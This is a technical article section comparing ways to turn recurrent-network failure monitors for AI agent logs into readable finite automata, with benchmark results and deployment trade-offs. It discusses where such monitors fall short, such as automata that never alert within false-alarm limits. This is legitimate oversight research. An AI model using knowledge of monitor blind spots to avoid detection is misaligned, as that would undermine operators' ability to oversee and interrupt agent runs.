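Huang and colleagues tested a similar model on agent logs, where the outcome is much noisier. They replaced the GRU with a probabilistic automaton with a risk for each state, and trained it together with the event symbols to predict failure within three steps. They then hardened the symbols and transitions. Four benchmarks, four limits on the number of states and three random seeds gave 48 automata. The table compares their average area under the precision–recall curve with that of the DFAs PrefixGuard builds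 by merging.

| Benchmark | Merged DFA | Limit 8 | Limit 16 | Limit 32 | Limit 64 | Lost to hardening | Never alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 0.506 | 0.417 | 0.425 | 0.414 | 0.426 | 0.09–0.11 | 7 of 12 |
| τ²-Bench | 0.638 | 0.487 | 0.538 | 0.537 | 0.535 | 0.04–0.09 | 0 of 12 |
| TerminalBench | 0.398 | 0.318 | 0.302 | 0.353 | 0.359 | 0.07–0.10 | 6 of 12 |
| WebArena | 0.776 | 0.776 | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.798 | 0.05–0.07 | 12 of 12 |

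Direct training did slightly better than merging on WebArena. On the other three benchmarks, it trailed merging by 0.04 to 0.10 even at the best state limit, and allowing 64 states instead of 8 did not close the gap. The loss from hardening was large enough to account for the whole gap on SkillsBench and TerminalBench. On τ²-Bench with a limit of 16 states, the loss was 0.04 and the gap was 0.10, so something else must also have contributed to the gap.

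Under the same 10% limit on false alarms, 25 of the 48 automata never alerted, including all 12 for WebArena. Even on τ²-Bench, where every automaton alerted, those limited to 16 states caught only 84% of failing runs. The merged DFAs caught 99.6%, although that figure excludes alerts on the final step, while the 84% includes them.

Merging may do better because its symbols come from training with a GRU, which can use graded probabilities while the symbols are being learned. If so, the network would be useful for building the automaton even if nobody deployed it. Rudin does not object to this, and accepts incomprehensible models as tools for exploring data and setting a baseline.

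### Building automata without a network

In August 2026, Cho and colleagues published a method that builds the automaton without a neural network. They give each message in a log a readable label, such as the name of the tool the agent called, and build a tree of the labelled runs. They then merge all nodes that follow the same label and drop most transitions that occur only once. An automaton for an agent with 20 kinds of action therefore has 21 states, one for each kind of action and one for the start.

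This rule guarantees a small automaton, but each state records only the latest action. For the three-failures rule, the states would be "start", "after a failure" and "after a success", so the automaton could not distinguish one failure from two.

The largest automaton, for telecoms customer service, had 43 states, compared with 75 for Alergia. RPNI still had 63,897 states when it reached its two-minute limit, but it is designed for data that include rejected sequences, and it received none here. The small automata could replay at least 99.7% of the steps in new runs and rejected random sequences.

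Cho and colleagues found that the share of a run that the automaton could replay predicted failure no better than chance. Their good predictions come from a classifier that combines many decision trees and uses statistics about each state, so a person would again struggle to follow the final step. On runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, adding the state statistics raised the probability of ranking a failing run above a successful one from 79.3% to 81.3% in a matched comparison.

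Cho and colleagues also built a monitor that a person can read in full. It has two rules, one about how often the agent loops and one about how many different states it has visited. On SWE-agent, it alerted after about a third of a run on average and reached an F1 of 0.904. But 84% of the runs failed, so flagging every run would have scored 0.914.

### Making the network itself nearly finite

Developers can also keep a recurrent network but train it to behave more like an automaton. *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) introduced one such design, and *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions* (Wang, Lawrence and Niepert, 2022) developed it further. Between symbols, the network moves probabilistically among a finite set of learned states, which makes an automaton easier to extract. With an external memory, the design also works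 for balanced parentheses and palindromes, which no DFA can recognise. In those cases, a table of the states would leave out part of the information the network stores.

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) extracted discrete machines that allow mathematical proofs. Their networks move around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time, rather than classifying sequences. They learn from step-by-step records of a correct procedure for addition, multiplication or running other programs. After training on additions of numbers of up to three digits, several networks passed every test with numbers of up to 5,000 digits.

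There are two ways to extract the machine:

- **Clustering.** Connect hidden vectors that lie within a distance ε of each other and treat each connected group as a state. Merge states when a symbol leads from one of them to several others. If a merge produces a contradiction, halve ε and start again.
- **Sharpening.** Use a network whose transitions are probabilities, as in DeepDFA. Continue training with a growing penalty on spread-out probabilities, then keep only the most likely transition and action.

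Eight proofs show that the extracted machines carry out the intended procedures on valid inputs of every length. The language model GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, the researchers checked the arguments, and a program checks the individual transitions.

These proofs apply to the extracted machines and carry over to the networks only under further conditions. If a machine was extracted by clustering, every future path of the network's hidden vector must follow the extracted graph. In one experiment, the graph stopped changing after 23 sampled runs, but a later run could still deviate from it.

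For sharpening, the hidden vector must stay within some distance ε of the vector that has a 1 for the machine's current state and zeros elsewhere, at every step of every valid input. At that exact vector, the correct action's score must also exceed every other action's score by more than ε + 2ρ, where ρ is the largest rounding error in a score. Suppose this margin is 0.9, ε is 0.1 and ρ is 0.001. Straying from the exact vector can reduce the margin to 0.8, and rounding can reduce it further to 0.798. The correct action still scores highest, so the network reads the same next symbol as the machine, and the argument applies again at the next step.

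Small errors can add up over an unlimited number of steps, but this would matter less for a monitor whose runs have a maximum length. If every transition puts at most one ten-millionth of its probability on the wrong states, a vector that starts out exact is off by at most 0.0002 after 1,000 steps. A developer could then prove that the network matches its automaton instead of assuming it. But Papazov and colleagues studied procedures with one correct action at every step. On agent logs, hardening made predictions clearly worse, and such a proof would not make either the network or the automaton good at predicting failure.

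Tests on inputs as short as the training examples would not have been enough even for arithmetic. The correct procedure for binary addition has 11 states. Papazov and colleagues constructed a 14-state machine that matches it on all numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on some longer ones.

### Which model to deploy

Deploying the automaton is reasonable when it does the monitor's job about as well as the network. The PrefixGuard automata for τ²-Bench come close at a horizon of three steps, losing only a little over half a step of warning in a run of average length. An operator might accept that loss to get a transition table that a program can check completely. The case for the automaton is stronger if its symbols are readable labels such as tool names, because the monitor then contains no neural network.

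Keeping both models makes sense when the extra warning is valuable, as on TerminalBench, where the GRU alerts about three steps earlier. The auditor can use the automaton to find suspicious patterns but has to confirm them on the GRU. The operator could also let only the automaton interrupt a run and treat the GRU's alerts as advice to look at the log. Every interruption would then have a cause that someone could look up in the table. But the developers would have to maintain two models, and retraining the GRU would mean building and interpreting a new automaton.

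On WebArena, the automata never alert within the limit on false alarms, and at most horizons they describe the GRU's alerts poorly. Using the GRU without an automaton and testing rules on it directly makes more sense there. The developers could then also give the GRU the full step records instead of the event symbols, which are needed mainly for the automaton and make the GRU's risk ranking slightly worse.
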